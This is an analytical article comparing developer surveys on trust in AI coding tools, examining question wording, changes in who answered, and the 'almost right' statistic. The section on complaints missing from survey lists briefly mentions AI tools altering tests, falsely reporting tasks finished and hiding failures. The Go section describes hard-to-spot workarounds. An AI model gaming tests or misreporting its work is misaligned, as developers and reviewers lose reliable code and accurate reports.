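| Favourable (2026: somewhat favourable) | 36.8% | 30.4% |
| Indifferent (2026: neutral) | 17.6% | 15.3% |
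| Unfavourable (2026: somewhat unfavourable) | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Very unfavourable | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| Unsure | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The new labels probably led some people to choose a different answer. A developer with a plainly favourable view could choose "favourable" in 2025 but had to choose between "somewhat" and "very" favourable in 2026. This might explain much of the apparent growth in enthusiasm. The 2026 question also covered AI at work, including agents, rather than AI tools in the development workflow.

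A bigger problem is that the two surveys probably put the favourability question to different groups. It had 14,428 answers in 2026, nearly the same number as the trust question, so it too probably went mainly to users. In 2025, non-users also answered it. If they were even slightly less favourable than users that year, the two-point rise overstates any improvement among users, and a moderate gap between the groups would mean that favourability among users fell. In the extreme case where no non-users viewed AI favourably, 76% of users did in 2025, and the 62.0% in 2026 would be a steep fall. That is unlikely, since some non-users were planning to start using AI.

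Unfavourable views seem to have become more common among users. They made up 20.4% of answers in 2025, when the base included non-users, and 21.5% in 2026, when it mostly excluded them. Some of this may have little to do with the quality of AI's output. Antipov reports that almost 59% of respondents in 2026 gave a reason for deliberately avoiding AI at work or in their studies. The most common reason, at 17.1%, was fear of losing skills or training their own replacement.

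Stack Overflow also ran two smaller "pulse surveys" in 2026. It designed the February one, on learning with AI, with OpenAI, and almost 900 people answered. The survey's question about lack of trust as a barrier has no earlier figure to compare with, so we can't tell from it whether trust had changed.

The April survey, with 1,100 respondents, allows a closer comparison. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of respondents with strong concerns about the accuracy of agents fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and the share with strong concerns about security fell from 56% to 44%. Over the same period, the use of agents at work rose from 31% to 59%. People may have become less worried as they gained experience with agents, or the survey may have reached more people who already liked them.

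There are reasons for caution about the fall, though. In 2025 respondents reacted to a statement that they were concerned about accuracy, while the 2026 article describes accuracy as a barrier to using agents, which is a stronger claim. The 47% is also hard to reconcile with the article's breakdown by job, where the share who "definitely agree" that accuracy is a concern ranges from 28% to 41% across five groups. In June, Stack Overflow then contradicted the finding, writing in *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) that developers' concerns about AI code "have grown".

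### What the new question measures better

Results from the 2026 question are hard to compare with those from earlier years, but the new wording is a better way to learn how people use AI. Developers who trust AI only for low-risk tasks can now say so, and those who merge AI code because they can test it also have an answer that fits.

The answers also help explain how AI tools can be both heavily used and widely doubted. Many developers seem to accept that the tools make mistakes and to use them where mistakes are easy to find. Their other answers are consistent with this. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. In the April pulse survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

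This is more useful than a single trust score to a company deciding how to introduce AI tools. If nearly half of users trust output they can easily check, then better tests and smaller, more readable changes might increase reliance even if the model stays the same. The survey can't establish that, because it records the conditions developers say they apply, not whether they actually check the output.

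The wording also doesn't define "easily verify". One respondent may take it to mean reading every line, and another may take it to mean checking that the tests pass. Ardan Labs reports that 58.1% of respondents use AI to write or improve tests, so for some of them the same tool may have produced both the code and the tests. A developer who relies on such tests could choose the 48% answer in good faith and still miss code that passes them without working correctly.

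## Do DORA, JetBrains and GitHub find the same decline?

None of the three finds the same decline. DORA, Google's research programme, found that the share of respondents with little or no trust in AI's output fell from 39% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, while distrust rose in Stack Overflow's surveys. But DORA changed its question between the two years, so its improvement is almost as hard to interpret as Stack Overflow's decline. The JetBrains and GitHub surveys don't provide a trend in trust that could resolve the disagreement.

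### Fewer sceptics, but no more enthusiasts

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025. Stack Overflow's survey ran from 29 May to 23 June, so the two overlapped by eleven days. A new AI model or a widely reported failure is therefore unlikely to explain why their results differ.

DORA asked how much respondents trusted the quality of AI's output, with five possible answers:

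| Trust in the quality of AI's output | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11.9% | 7% |
| A little | 27.3% | 23% |
| Somewhat | about 37% | 46% |
| A lot or a great deal | about 24% | 24% |

The 2025 column is complete, and its last row combines the 20% who trusted the output a lot and the 4% who trusted it a great deal. For 2024, DORA (2024) gives exact figures only for the two lowest answers. The 24% in the 2024 column comes from a preview of that year's results, in which DORA called trust in AI-generated code "relatively low", and the share for "somewhat" is calculated by subtracting the other answers from 100%. If the preview used an earlier version of the data, the last two rows could be slightly off.

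The nine-point fall in low trust is too large to be random error. The 2024 survey had about 3,000 respondents, and with samples of this size, chance alone would rarely move the figure by more than two or three points. But all of the movement was from the bottom of the scale to the middle. The share with a lot or a great deal of trust stayed the same, even though AI companies had released several generations of better models between the two surveys.

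### How a rise in trust came to look like a fall

Some coverage of the 2025 results suggests that trust fell in DORA's survey too. Under the subheading "AI trust issues rise", TechTarget's *Google DORA* reports that 70% of respondents trusted AI's output in 2025, against 87.9% in 2024. The same sentence also reports that the share with little or no trust fell from 39.2% to 30%.

Both can't be true if "trust" means the same thing each time, because every respondent chose just one answer. In 2025 the two groups add up to 100%, but in 2024 they add up to 127%. The 87.9% is the share who DORA says had "some level of trust", and it includes the 27.3% who trusted AI-generated code only a little. The 70% leaves those people out. Any consistent definition gives a different picture:

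| Answers counted as trust | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least "a little" | 87.9% | 93% | up 5 points |
| At least "somewhat" | about 61% | 70% | up 9 points |
| "A lot" or "a great deal" | about 24% | 24% | none |

None of the three rows shows a decline. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that trust had not improved in proportion to the growth in use, which fits the last row. He also thought that complete trust in AI "would be wrong" and that teams need checks on its output.

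In Google's announcement, *How are developers using AI?*, Salva (2025) calls it a "trust paradox" that 90% of respondents use AI but only 24% trust it a lot or a great deal. He doesn't mention that low trust had become less common. A second article from The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever*, puts DORA's results next to Stack Overflow's 33% as examples of the same disconnect. The comparison is reasonable for a single year, since both surveys found that use is more common than strong trust, but it hides that trust was moving in opposite directions in the two surveys.

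### From "AI-generated code" to "AI-generated output"

In 2024, DORA asked how much respondents trusted "the quality of the output from AI-generated code" when they developed software. In 2025, it asked about "AI-generated output at work". Both questions covered the previous three months and used the same five levels of trust, but DORA dropped the answer "I don't know or NA" in 2025.

The executive summary of DORA's 2025 report nevertheless describes the 30% as people with little or no trust "in the code generated by AI". But the respondents had much more than code to consider when they answered. Among those whose jobs included each task, 71% used AI to write new code, 68% for literature reviews and 66% for proofreading.

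This change could raise the trust figure even if no one trusts AI more. A developer might trust AI a little to write code and a lot to summarise long documents. In 2024 she would have answered "a little", because the question was about code. In 2025 she had to give one answer for all uses, and might reasonably have chosen "somewhat". Many respondents like her would produce the shift DORA found, with fewer people at the bottom of the scale and more in the middle.

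Some evidence suggests that developers treat AI differently depending on the task. In a small study included in DORA's report, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tracked the eye movements of student developers using AI in a code editor. The students gave the AI chat nearly 19% of their visual attention during mechanical work, such as installing packages, but less than 1% when interpreting an obscure function. They sometimes ignored accurate suggestions that would have saved time. The study measured attention rather than trust, and the students may have wanted to understand the code for themselves. Still, the results suggest that a single answer about all "output at work" averages quite different attitudes.

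We can't tell how much of the nine-point change comes from the new wording. DORA could have measured this by giving half of its 2025 respondents the old question and half the new one. It used a similar method in 2024, when it randomly assigned people to predict AI's effects one, five or ten years ahead.

### Did DORA's base change too?

Much of the apparent fall in trust in Stack Overflow's survey could come from non-users who answered the question only in 2025. DORA's 2025 results could instead be skewed toward higher trust if non-users answered in 2024 but not in 2025.

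DORA's 2025 trust figures probably cover only people who use AI at work, although the chart is labelled "percentage of respondents", which would include the 10% who don't. The charts for reliance and frequency of use are labelled "percentage of AI users". The chart of AI's effect on productivity has the same label as the trust chart, but only 9% of people in it reported no effect. If non-users had answered that question, most of them would presumably have chosen "no impact", which would mean that almost no users chose it. So the productivity question probably went only to users, and the trust question, which is in the same part of the questionnaire, probably did too.

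For 2024, DORA reports that 75.9% of respondents relied on AI for at least one task. If the other 24.1% also answered the trust question, they could account for the whole change. Low trust among people who relied on AI would have been 30% in 2024, the same as in 2025, if about 68% of the others had little or no trust:

39.2% = (75.9% × 30%) + (24.1% × 68%)

People who don't rely on AI could plausibly distrust it that much, but it's doubtful that many of them answered the trust question. In 2024, 75% of respondents reported that AI had made them more productive. If that figure included everyone who didn't rely on AI, nearly 99% of those who did would have had to report a gain. Most people who didn't rely on AI must therefore have skipped the productivity question or chosen "I don't know or NA", and they could do the same with the trust question. The trust percentages seem to exclude such answers,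 since the shares with and without trust add up to 99.8%.

Judging from the totals, DORA's base seems to have been mainly AI users in both years, so a change of base is a weaker explanation at DORA than at Stack Overflow.

### Two rather different samples

The respondents may have changed more than the base did. DORA recruits volunteers, as Stack Overflow does. *Get better at getting better* (Harvey and Park, 2025), a Google Cloud blog post published during the survey, invited readers to take part and began by mentioning "the fast-paced world of AI". DORA had also made AI the subject of its report, which until then had been about DevOps, the practice of combining software development with running the software. The new theme may have appealed more to people interested in AI.

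Respondents' answers about when they started using AI also suggest that DORA's 2024 and 2025 samples differ. DORA reports that half of the AI users in the 2025 sample had started using it at work by about April 2024. Since 90% of the sample used AI, that is about 45% of all respondents. But in DORA's early 2024 survey, 75.9% of respondents relied on AI.

Differences between the questions may explain some of this gap. Someone who occasionally asked a chatbot for a summary in 2024 might have reported relying on AI for that task, then later said she started using AI when her employer bought a coding assistant. People also misremember dates. But 31 percentage points is a large gap to explain this way, and the 2025 survey probably reached more late adopters.

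If so, we might expect the 2025 sample to be more sceptical, since people who waited longer to use AI probably had more doubts. But the share reporting low trust fell. Either people became more trusting once they started using the tools, or the new wording had a large effect. Either way, the 2024 and 2025 figures don't show the same group of people changing their minds.

The growth in use is uncertain for the same reasons. DORA calls the rise from 75.9% to 90% a "14.1% increase", but it is 14.1 percentage points. The two figures also measure different things, since the first is for relying on AI for at least one task and the second is for using AI tools at work. The executive summary says that 95% of respondents rely on AI, but that is the share of AI users who rely on it at least a little. The share of all respondents would be closer to 86%.

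### What DORA found about the causes and effects of trust

DORA's 2025 survey asked about reliance as well as trust, and the answers are distributed in much the same way:

| Level | Trust in the quality of AI's output | Reliance on AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7% | 5% |
| A little | 23% | 30% |
| Somewhat (trust) or a moderate amount (reliance) | 46% | 37% |
| A lot | 20% | 20% |
| A great deal | 4% | 8% |

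This makes the "trust paradox" less puzzling. The paradox comes from comparing how many people use AI at all with how many trust it a lot. When DORA compared individual answers, it found that people answered the questions about trust, reliance and how often they turn to AI "in a highly similar manner". Most respondents seem to rely on AI about as much as they trust it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 25% of users relied on AI at least a little but had little or no trust in it. Many of them may have relied on it only a little and trusted it a little.

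DORA suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. People need some trust to start using a tool, and the experience of using it can build more trust. This is plausible, but a survey taken at one time can't show which came first, as DORA acknowledges by calling its survey "a snapshot, not a video". Some people might also trust AI more and use it more because it suits their work.

The loop could also reduce trust. A developer who discovers a serious mistake may trust the tool less, use it less and miss the chance to see it improve. DORA doesn't report how often this happens. The loop also doesn't explain why the share of respondents with strong trust stayed at 24% while use grew.

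Interviews help explain why moderate trust may be enough. In 2024, DORA spoke to developers who expected to adjust AI-generated code before using it. One compared using AI-generated code to the early days of Stack Overflow, when people copied answers from apparent experts "and things explode". Another thought their company wasn't worried about developers pasting in AI-generated code, because it already had many layers of checks. DORA concluded that developers don't need to trust AI completely to find it useful, as long as they can fix its output and their usual quality checks still work. Developers interviewed for the 2025 report made the same comparison with Stack Overflow.

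If trust depends on such checks, an employer could affect it without changing the AI tool. The questionnaire for DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) included questions about trust in AI-generated code and twelve statements about the respondent's organisation, covering matters such as clear AI policies, time to learn during working hours and efforts to ease worries about losing jobs. In its 2024 report, DORA advises companies to build trust by letting developers try AI in a test environment or on low-risk work. This is sensible advice, but even if people at companies with such practices trust AI more, the practices may not be the cause. A company enthusiastic about AI could both train its staff and attract people who already like the tools.

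The effects of trust are harder to isolate because of how DORA measures AI adoption. In 2024 its adoption score combined general reliance on AI with reliance for six tasks, such as writing code and tests. In 2025 it combined reliance, frequency of use and trust. So when DORA reports that greater adoption goes with better code or more productive people, the adoption score already includes trust. Good results could explain some of that relationship, since people whose projects are going well have more reason to trust their tools. The report doesn't show what happens when people rely heavily on AI but trust it little, which would be more useful to a company worried about unchecked code.

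### Better code, less stable software

In 2025, 59% of DORA's respondents thought AI had improved their code, 30% saw no effect and 10% thought it had made their code worse. More than half of those who saw an improvement called it slight.

The results for finished software are less encouraging. DORA distinguishes *throughput*, which is how quickly and how often a team gets changes to its users, from *instability*, which is how often those changes cause failures or need unplanned repairs. It estimates how each outcome differs between otherwise similar respondents with different levels of AI adoption:

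| Outcome when AI adoption is higher | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality | better | better |
| Throughput | slightly lower | higher |
| Instability | higher | higher |

For 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in adoption was associated with a 3.4% improvement in code quality, a 1.5% reduction in throughput and a 7.2% reduction in stability. It reported its 2025 results in standard deviations, a measure of how much respondents' answers vary, so the effect sizes can't be compared directly with those for 2024. DORA also used a new adoption score in 2025 that includes trust, which makes the change in throughput uncertain. But adoption was associated with higher instability in both years, under both versions of the score.

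DORA considers three explanations for how code could get better while software breaks more often. Its main hypothesis is that AI helps people write more code in the same time, so they release larger changes, which are harder to check and more likely to cause trouble. In that case, each line might be as good as before. Reviews may also have become faster because people trust AI-generated code "a bit too much". Finally, developers may have lowered their standard for good code, because AI can now help them understand code they would once have found confusing.

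The data can't separate these explanations. Respondents themselves judge the quality of the code and estimate how often their releases fail. A developer sees the code when she writes it, but a failure may appear weeks later in a part of the system that another team maintains. She could honestly report good code and growing trust while her company's software becomes less reliable.

DORA's results on instability don't support the idea that low trust fell because developers noticed AI's output becoming more dependable. They don't contradict it either, because instability also depends on testing and release practices. In 2025, DORA also checked whether instability does less harm where AI adoption is higher, for instance because teams with AI can repair failures quickly. It found no sign of this, as instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

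### JetBrains ranks concerns

JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2025* (2025) draws on 24,534 responses collected between April and June 2025, about five times as many as DORA's survey. JetBrains also weights its results, while DORA's headline percentages describe only the people who responded.

Weighting helps when a survey has too many respondents from one group. If JetBrains customers make up 60% of respondents but 30% of developers, the company can count each customer half as much and count the others more. But weighting can't correct for attitudes that affect who responds within each group. If German Java programmers who like AI are more likely to complete a survey than German Java programmers who don't, changing the weight of the whole group won't fix that imbalance.

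The JetBrains result closest to the question of trust is a ranking of developers' concerns about AI, which includes the inconsistent quality of AI-generated code. That concern is closer to DORA's subject, quality, than to Stack Overflow's, accuracy. Inconsistent quality forces developers to check everything a tool writes, whereas they can learn what to use a consistently mediocre tool for.

A ranking of concerns doesn't measure how much people trust AI, though. Inconsistent quality could remain the top concern even if the share of developers naming it fell from 40% to 20% in a year, as long as the other concerns became less common too. And a developer can be concerned about quality because she uses AI for important work, while someone who has never tried it may be more concerned about privacy or losing skills.

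The 2025 JetBrains report covers only one year. To show a trend, JetBrains would need at least two waves with the same question, answer options, respondent base and weighting. It offers the anonymised answers for download, so outsiders can check who was in the base and how concerns differ between frequent and occasional users. Until someone does this for several waves with matching questions, the JetBrains data can't support either side in the disagreement between DORA and Stack Overflow.

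### GitHub asks about use and benefits

GitHub's 2023 and 2024 surveys don't provide a trust figure to compare with DORA's or Stack Overflow's. GitHub mainly asked developers whether they used AI coding tools and what benefits they saw or expected. The 2023 survey covered developers at large companies in the United States, and the 2024 survey added Brazil, India and Germany.

Developers can expect AI to help them without trusting its output. A developer who expects AI to save her two hours a week, even after the time she spends correcting its mistakes, could give GitHub a positive answer and still tell Stack Overflow that she distrusts the output. The 2024 figures on perceived code quality come closer to measuring trust, but they have a similar problem because the code she merges includes her own corrections.

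The two GitHub surveys are also hard to compare with each other. Only a quarter of the 2024 sample came from the United States, so a change in the overall results could reflect the three added countries. The 2024 survey also asked only whether developers had *ever* used AI coding tools. A developer who tried one, disliked it and gave it up still counts as a user, so this measure can't show a loss of trust.

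GitHub has since taken part in DORA's research. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (Kim and Harvey, 2025), a conference presentation of the 2025 results, lists GitHub and its competitor GitLab among the organisations that worked with DORA that year. DORA and GitHub are therefore not fully independent sources, and the 2025 DORA report has links to companies that sell AI coding tools.

### Why DORA and Stack Overflow disagree

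Only DORA and Stack Overflow have figures for trust in both 2024 and 2025:

| Survey | Year | What it asked about | Base | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 2024 | Trust in the quality of AI-generated code | Technology professionals, probably mostly AI users | Starting point |
| DORA | 2025 | Trust in the quality of AI-generated output at work | Technology professionals, probably only AI users | Low trust down 9 points |
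| Stack Overflow | 2024 | Trust in the accuracy of AI tools' output | AI users | Starting point |
| Stack Overflow | 2025 | The same | AI users and non-users | Distrust up 15 points |
| JetBrains | 2025 | Concerns about AI, including inconsistent code quality | Developers, weighted | No trend in trust |
| GitHub | 2023 | Use and expected benefits | Developers at large US companies | No trust figure |
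| GitHub | 2024 | Use and perceived benefits, including code quality | Enterprise software teams in four countries | No trust figure |

The two surveys differ in many ways, but most of those differences already existed in 2024. They could explain why one survey finds more trust than the other. But to explain why trust rose in one and fell in the other, we need something that changed, or a reason the same events would affect the two surveys differently.

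DORA's response scale gives respondents no way to express active distrust, which probably explains much of why 45.7% of Stack Overflow's respondents distrusted AI in 2025 when only 7% of DORA's had no trust in it. But in 2024, low trust among DORA's respondents (39.2%) was more common than distrust among Stack Overflow's (30.4%), and a year later the order was reversed. The scales alone can't explain that reversal, because each survey's scale had the same steps in both years.

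The difference between accuracy and quality has the same limitation, with one exception. AI-generated code might have become tidier without becoming more correct, in which case trust in its quality could rise while trust in its accuracy stayed the same or fell. One developer interviewed by DORA praised AI for following "code standards that I might have accidentally forgotten", which is about quality rather than accuracy. But the same developer also thought that code "either works or it doesn't", and judged AI's code good enough on that basis too. This isn't enough to show that developers' views of the two had diverged.

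Differences between the respondents are a more plausible explanation for the disagreement. DORA surveys technology professionals, including managers and others who may read little code, while Stack Overflow's respondents include students and hobbyists. The students don't explain the disagreement, because trust also fell among the professional developers in Stack Overflow's survey, from 41.6% to 32.3%. But both surveys rely on volunteers, and both samples changed. Stack Overflow's shrank, perhaps because developers who were happy with AI visited the site less. DORA's grew by about two thirds as the programme focused more on AI. Each change could have moved that survey's result in the direction it reported.

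Both surveys also changed between 2024 and 2025. Stack Overflow started asking non-users about trust, and DORA stopped asking specifically about code. Including non-users can account for nearly all of Stack Overflow's increase in distrust. The broader question could account for some or all of DORA's improvement, but there is no similar calculation of how much.

The answers at the bottom of each scale are also easier to explain by a sudden arrival of non-users in Stack Overflow's results than by a sharp loss of trust among AI users. The share answering "highly distrust" more than doubled at Stack Overflow, while the share answering "not at all" fell from 11.9% to 7% at DORA. If AI users had turned strongly against the tools in the first half of 2025, that should have shown up at least slightly in DORA's results, even with its broader question.

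The two surveys may not disagree much about people who use AI. Both sets of results are compatible with little or no fall in these users' trust in the accuracy of code. A fall of the full ten points among users is harder to reconcile with DORA, unless the new wording and respondents hid a large loss of trust in AI-generated code. Google's interest in good news about AI is a weak reason to dismiss DORA's result, since the same reports link AI to less stable software.

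Another DORA survey with the 2025 wording would have helped, and DORA (2025) was still telling people to wait for one when it updated its survey page that December. But *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA announced in September 2026 that it would have no survey or report that year. Alex Circei runs Waydev, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work and hopes to benefit from the survey's absence. He says DORA wants to work faster than a yearly survey allows and to rely more on interviews and observation. DORA therefore has no trust figure for 2026, the year Stack Overflow replaced its own question.

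## What does "almost right, but not quite" record?

The surveys differ on whether trust in AI coding tools fell, but in all of them developers complain about the output. The most quoted complaint comes from Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which 66% of respondents had encountered "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". The figure measures how many developers have noticed such an answer at some point, but not how often they get one, how much trouble it causes or what was wrong with the code.

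### The question and its seven answers

Stack Overflow asked, "When using AI tools, which of the following problems or frustrations have you encountered?" Respondents could select every answer that applied to them, and 31,476 people (64.2% of the sample) did the question:

| Answer | All who answered | Regular AI users, at most |
|---|---|---|
| AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite | 66.0% | 86% |
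| Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming | 45.2% | 59% |
| I don't use AI tools regularly | 23.5% | – |
| I've become less confident in my own problem-solving | 20.0% | 26% |
| It's hard to understand how or why the code works | 16.3% | 21% |
| Other (write in) | 11.6% | 15% |
| I haven't encountered any problems | 4.0% | 5% |

The last column assumes that people who don't use AI tools regularly ticked no other item. Under that assumption, all the other ticks came from the remaining 76.5%, so 86% of regular users (66/76.5) ticked the "almost right" item.

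But some respondents probably ticked both "almost right" and the option for not using AI regularly. A developer who tried an assistant, got several nearly correct functions and gave it up could truthfully tick both. If everyone who doesn't use AI regularly had also ticked "almost right", the share among regular users would be only 56%, which is (66 − 23.5)/76.5. The true share is probably closer to 86%, since many of the people who don't use AI regularly have never used it. "Regularly" is also vague. In the same survey, 35.2% of respondents used AI monthly, less often or never, but only 23.5% said they don't use it regularly, so some occasional users may have counted themselves as regular ones.

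### How 66% became 45%

The figure of 45% that many readers will have seen for "almost right" comes from Stack Overflow's own announcement of the results, which swapped the two largest numbers. The post gives 45% for "almost right" and 66% for developers who spend more time fixing such code. Stack Overflow first published it in July 2025 and republished it in December with the same mistake. The error is detectable from the post itself, which calls the 45% complaint the number-one frustration and then gives a higher figure for another one.

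Stack Overflow let respondents tick more than one frustration and did not ask them to choose a top one. The shares in the table add up to 187%, so the average respondent ticked almost two answers. The results can therefore show that "almost right" was the most common frustration, but not that it was the biggest. The results page still calls it the "biggest single frustration", and an Ars Technica article, *Developer survey shows trust in AI coding tools is falling*, describes the 45% as the share who named it as their top frustration.

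VentureBeat (2025) matches the two numbers to the right options, but reports that debugging takes more time "than expected". The survey's option has no point of comparison, so respondents could have been comparing it with debugging their own code, debugging a colleague's or writing the code themselves.

Treating every "almost right" response as a report of slower debugging overstates how many developers had that problem. No more than 45.2% of respondents reported slower debugging, so at least 20.8% ticked "almost right" without reporting it, nearly a third of everyone who ticked "almost right". These developers may have fixed the faults quickly, or thrown the code away and written their own.

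### One bad answer or one every day

The question has no time limit, and a developer who got one almost-right answer last winter ticks the same box as one who gets five a day. This makes the figure a poor guide to how reliable the tools are. If a tool gives an almost-right answer to a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that a developer has seen at least one after *n* requests is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

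Very different tools can produce nearly the same result:

| Requests so far | Almost-right answers | Chance of having seen at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 10 | 88% |
| 200 | 1 in 100 | 87% |
| 400 | 1 in 200 | 87% |

The formula simplifies by treating all requests as equally difficult and assuming that the developer notices every fault. But someone who makes ten requests a day reaches 200 in about a month of work. After a year, almost every daily user of even a very good tool would have seen an almost-right answer.

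By that reasoning, it is a little surprising that the share among regular users was only 86%. The rest may have missed or forgotten the faults, or may not consider a small correction a problem. Answers to the item therefore depend partly on what each developer finds worth complaining about.

Developers can tick "almost right, but not quite" and still like AI tools. In the same survey, 66% of respondents ticked it and 59.7% viewed using AI favourably. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of them did both, because the two shares add up to 125.7%. Favourable views were most common among daily users, who have the most chances to meet almost-right answers. VentureBeat puts the share at 88% for daily users and 64% for weekly users.

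DORA's questionnaire avoids some of these difficulties by setting a period and allowing for degrees. DORA asks how AI has affected the quality of the respondent's code over the last three months, on a seven-step scale from "extremely worsened" to "extremely improved". But this measures the code after developers have corrected it, so DORA's mostly positive answers don't contradict Stack Overflow's 66%.

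### Complaints that weren't on the list

Stack Overflow's list of problems has no option for code that is plainly wrong. Someone whose assistant produces code that doesn't run has to choose "almost right", complain about debugging or write in an answer. The survey therefore can't show that an inability to write code is a less common complaint than answers that look usable and turn out to be wrong. Still, the result is often read that way, and ADTmag, for example, concludes that the inability bothers developers less.

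The options also don't mention altered tests, false reports that a task is finished, or hidden failures, such as code that suppresses an error message instead of dealing with its cause. A developer who found a planted answer like the one in the median example might tick "almost right", since the code passes its test and fails elsewhere, while another might use the write-in box. About 3,650 people wrote something in, but the results page gives only the number of responses. Sorting those answers by hand would take little effort and could show whether anyone was complaining about test gaming in mid-2025.

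### What Go developers wrote

*Results from the 2025 Go Developer Survey* (Kulesza, 2026) reports on a survey of people who use Go, a programming language developed at Google. The Go team asked them to describe, in their own words, something good they had accomplished with AI tools and something that hadn't worked out well. A team member then read all the answers and sorted them into themes.

The main problem for 53% was that the tools produced code that didn't work. Another theme, at 30%, was poor quality even when the code worked. For example, one respondent was never satisfied with the code's consistency because it didn't follow the practices they wanted.

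Stack Overflow's list left out the first of these complaints. If half of Go developers think first of code that doesn't work, some of Stack Overflow's 66% may have had similar code in mind and chosen the nearest option. But "non-functional" is also broad, and could cover code that won't compile, code that crashes and code that gives wrong results for a few unusual inputs. Other people would call the last of these almost right. Whoever sorts the answers has to decide where each one belongs, and Kulesza doesn't mention a second reader checking these decisions.

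The 53% and the 66% can't be compared directly. People writing their own answers usually describe the one or two problems that come to mind, while a list reminds them of problems they might not have thought of. So open answers tend to show what bothers people most, and lists show how many have met each problem. The samples also differ. The Go team collected 7,070 responses in September 2025 through its blog, social media and random invitations inside two code editors, and kept 5,379 of them. The random invitations could reach developers who don't follow the Go project online, but anyone who saw the blog or social media invitations could also take part.

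One Go developer described a problem that neither Stack Overflow's options nor Kulesza's two themes capture well. When a method was missing, the AI tool would look for a workaround or rely on a side effect, which the developer said was sometimes "hard to recognize during code review". This isn't necessarily test gaming, since the tool may have been making a real attempt at the task, but it is much closer to a hidden failure than to an ordinary slip. The problem came up because the question let people explain what had happened.

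The benefits the developers mentioned most often included generating unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. Kulesza suggests that people see code quality as less critical in such cases. Lower standards would be a problem here, because weak tests let almost-right code through. But respondents added that the code still needed careful review, even in these successful cases.

Among the Go developers, 55% were satisfied with their AI tools, compared with 91% for Go itself. Only 17% mainly used the tools as unsupervised agents, so most of the complaints are probably about assistants that developers supervised fairly closely.

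### A single figure for "almost right"

Stack Overflow lists the question about frustrations among those it introduced in 2025, so there is no earlier figure. It's unclear whether the company asked it again in 2026. In the AI section of its announcement of the 2026 results, Stack Overflow mentions that some people feel frustrated but gives no new figure for "almost right". The 66% therefore doesn't show whether this frustration is becoming more or less common.

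The 2025 announcement nevertheless presents the frustrations as the cause of the fall in trust. They can explain the fall only if they changed or if developers started to mind them more. Nobody knows what share of developers would have ticked "almost right" in 2024, so the complaint may have become more or less common as stated trust fell.

Even a second figure would be hard to interpret, because developers now use AI for much more of their code. Sacha Greif, who runs the yearly State of Web Dev AI survey of web developers, reports in *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (2026) that the share of respondents' code generated by AI rose from 28% to 54% in a year. By the formula above, if the number of requests doubles, the tools have to make about half as many mistakes per request to keep the "almost right" figure level, so the figure could rise even while the tools improve.

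### Other lists of frustrations

The 2026 edition of Greif's survey asked more than 7,000 people for their top pain points with AI tools. Greif (2026) says in a conference talk, *The State of AI for Web Development*, that "hallucinations and inaccuracies" came first. (A coding tool hallucinates when it invents something, such as a function that doesn't exist.) The option was new, so its rank doesn't show that the problem grew. But WeAreDevelopers' *The State of WebDev AI 2025 Results* lists hallucinations and inaccuracies among the biggest pain points with coding assistants the year before. Perhaps they came up in a different question, or people wrote them in.

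Greif also reports that all the next pain points except rising costs became less common, and takes this to mean that "it's gotten better". The new option could have caused some of that decline. TokyoDev's *AI Usage* (2025), from a survey of developers in Japan, has a question with almost the same wording, which allowed at most three answers. If Greif's survey had the same limit, 100 respondents could make at most 300 choices. Suppose they used all 300 in both years, and 60 of them chose the new option in 2026. The older options would then share 240 choices instead of 300, a 20% fall even if every problem were as common as before.

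These lists separate wrong output from poor code, as the Go survey does. In TokyoDev's results, hallucinations and inaccuracies come first, code quality second and lack of context third. In WeAreDevelopers' account, hallucinations and inaccuracies also come before poor code quality, which 13% named. Three surveys with different formats therefore suggest that developers complain more about wrong output than about poor code. The labels may partly explain this order, however, since "inaccuracies" can cover almost any mistake.

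JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also mentions code quality and reliability among developers' concerns, along with security and a fear of losing control. But developers can worry about reliability without ever receiving unreliable code.

A few surveys include questions about the effort of checking and correcting AI's work. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 report, and 38% think reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's. Unlike Stack Overflow's option about debugging, this specifies what AI-generated code is compared with. The extra effort doesn't necessarily mean that the code contains more mistakes, because a reviewer can ask a colleague why she wrote something a certain way but may not get a reliable explanation from an AI tool.

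The extra work may also fall on someone other than the person who asked for the code. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by Atlassian, which sells project management software. Engineering leaders in that survey reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. The share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The drop could be due to faulty output, or to developers now comparing their work with last year's, when they were already using AI.

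## Does stated trust match what developers do?

Developers' stated trust only loosely matches what they do. They routinely use AI tools whose output they don't fully trust, which makes sense as long as they check it. But many admit that they don't always check, and in the best-known experiment, developers were badly wrong about how much time the tools saved them.

### The METR trial of 2025

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran that experiment in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. The developers first predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each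 task. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%.

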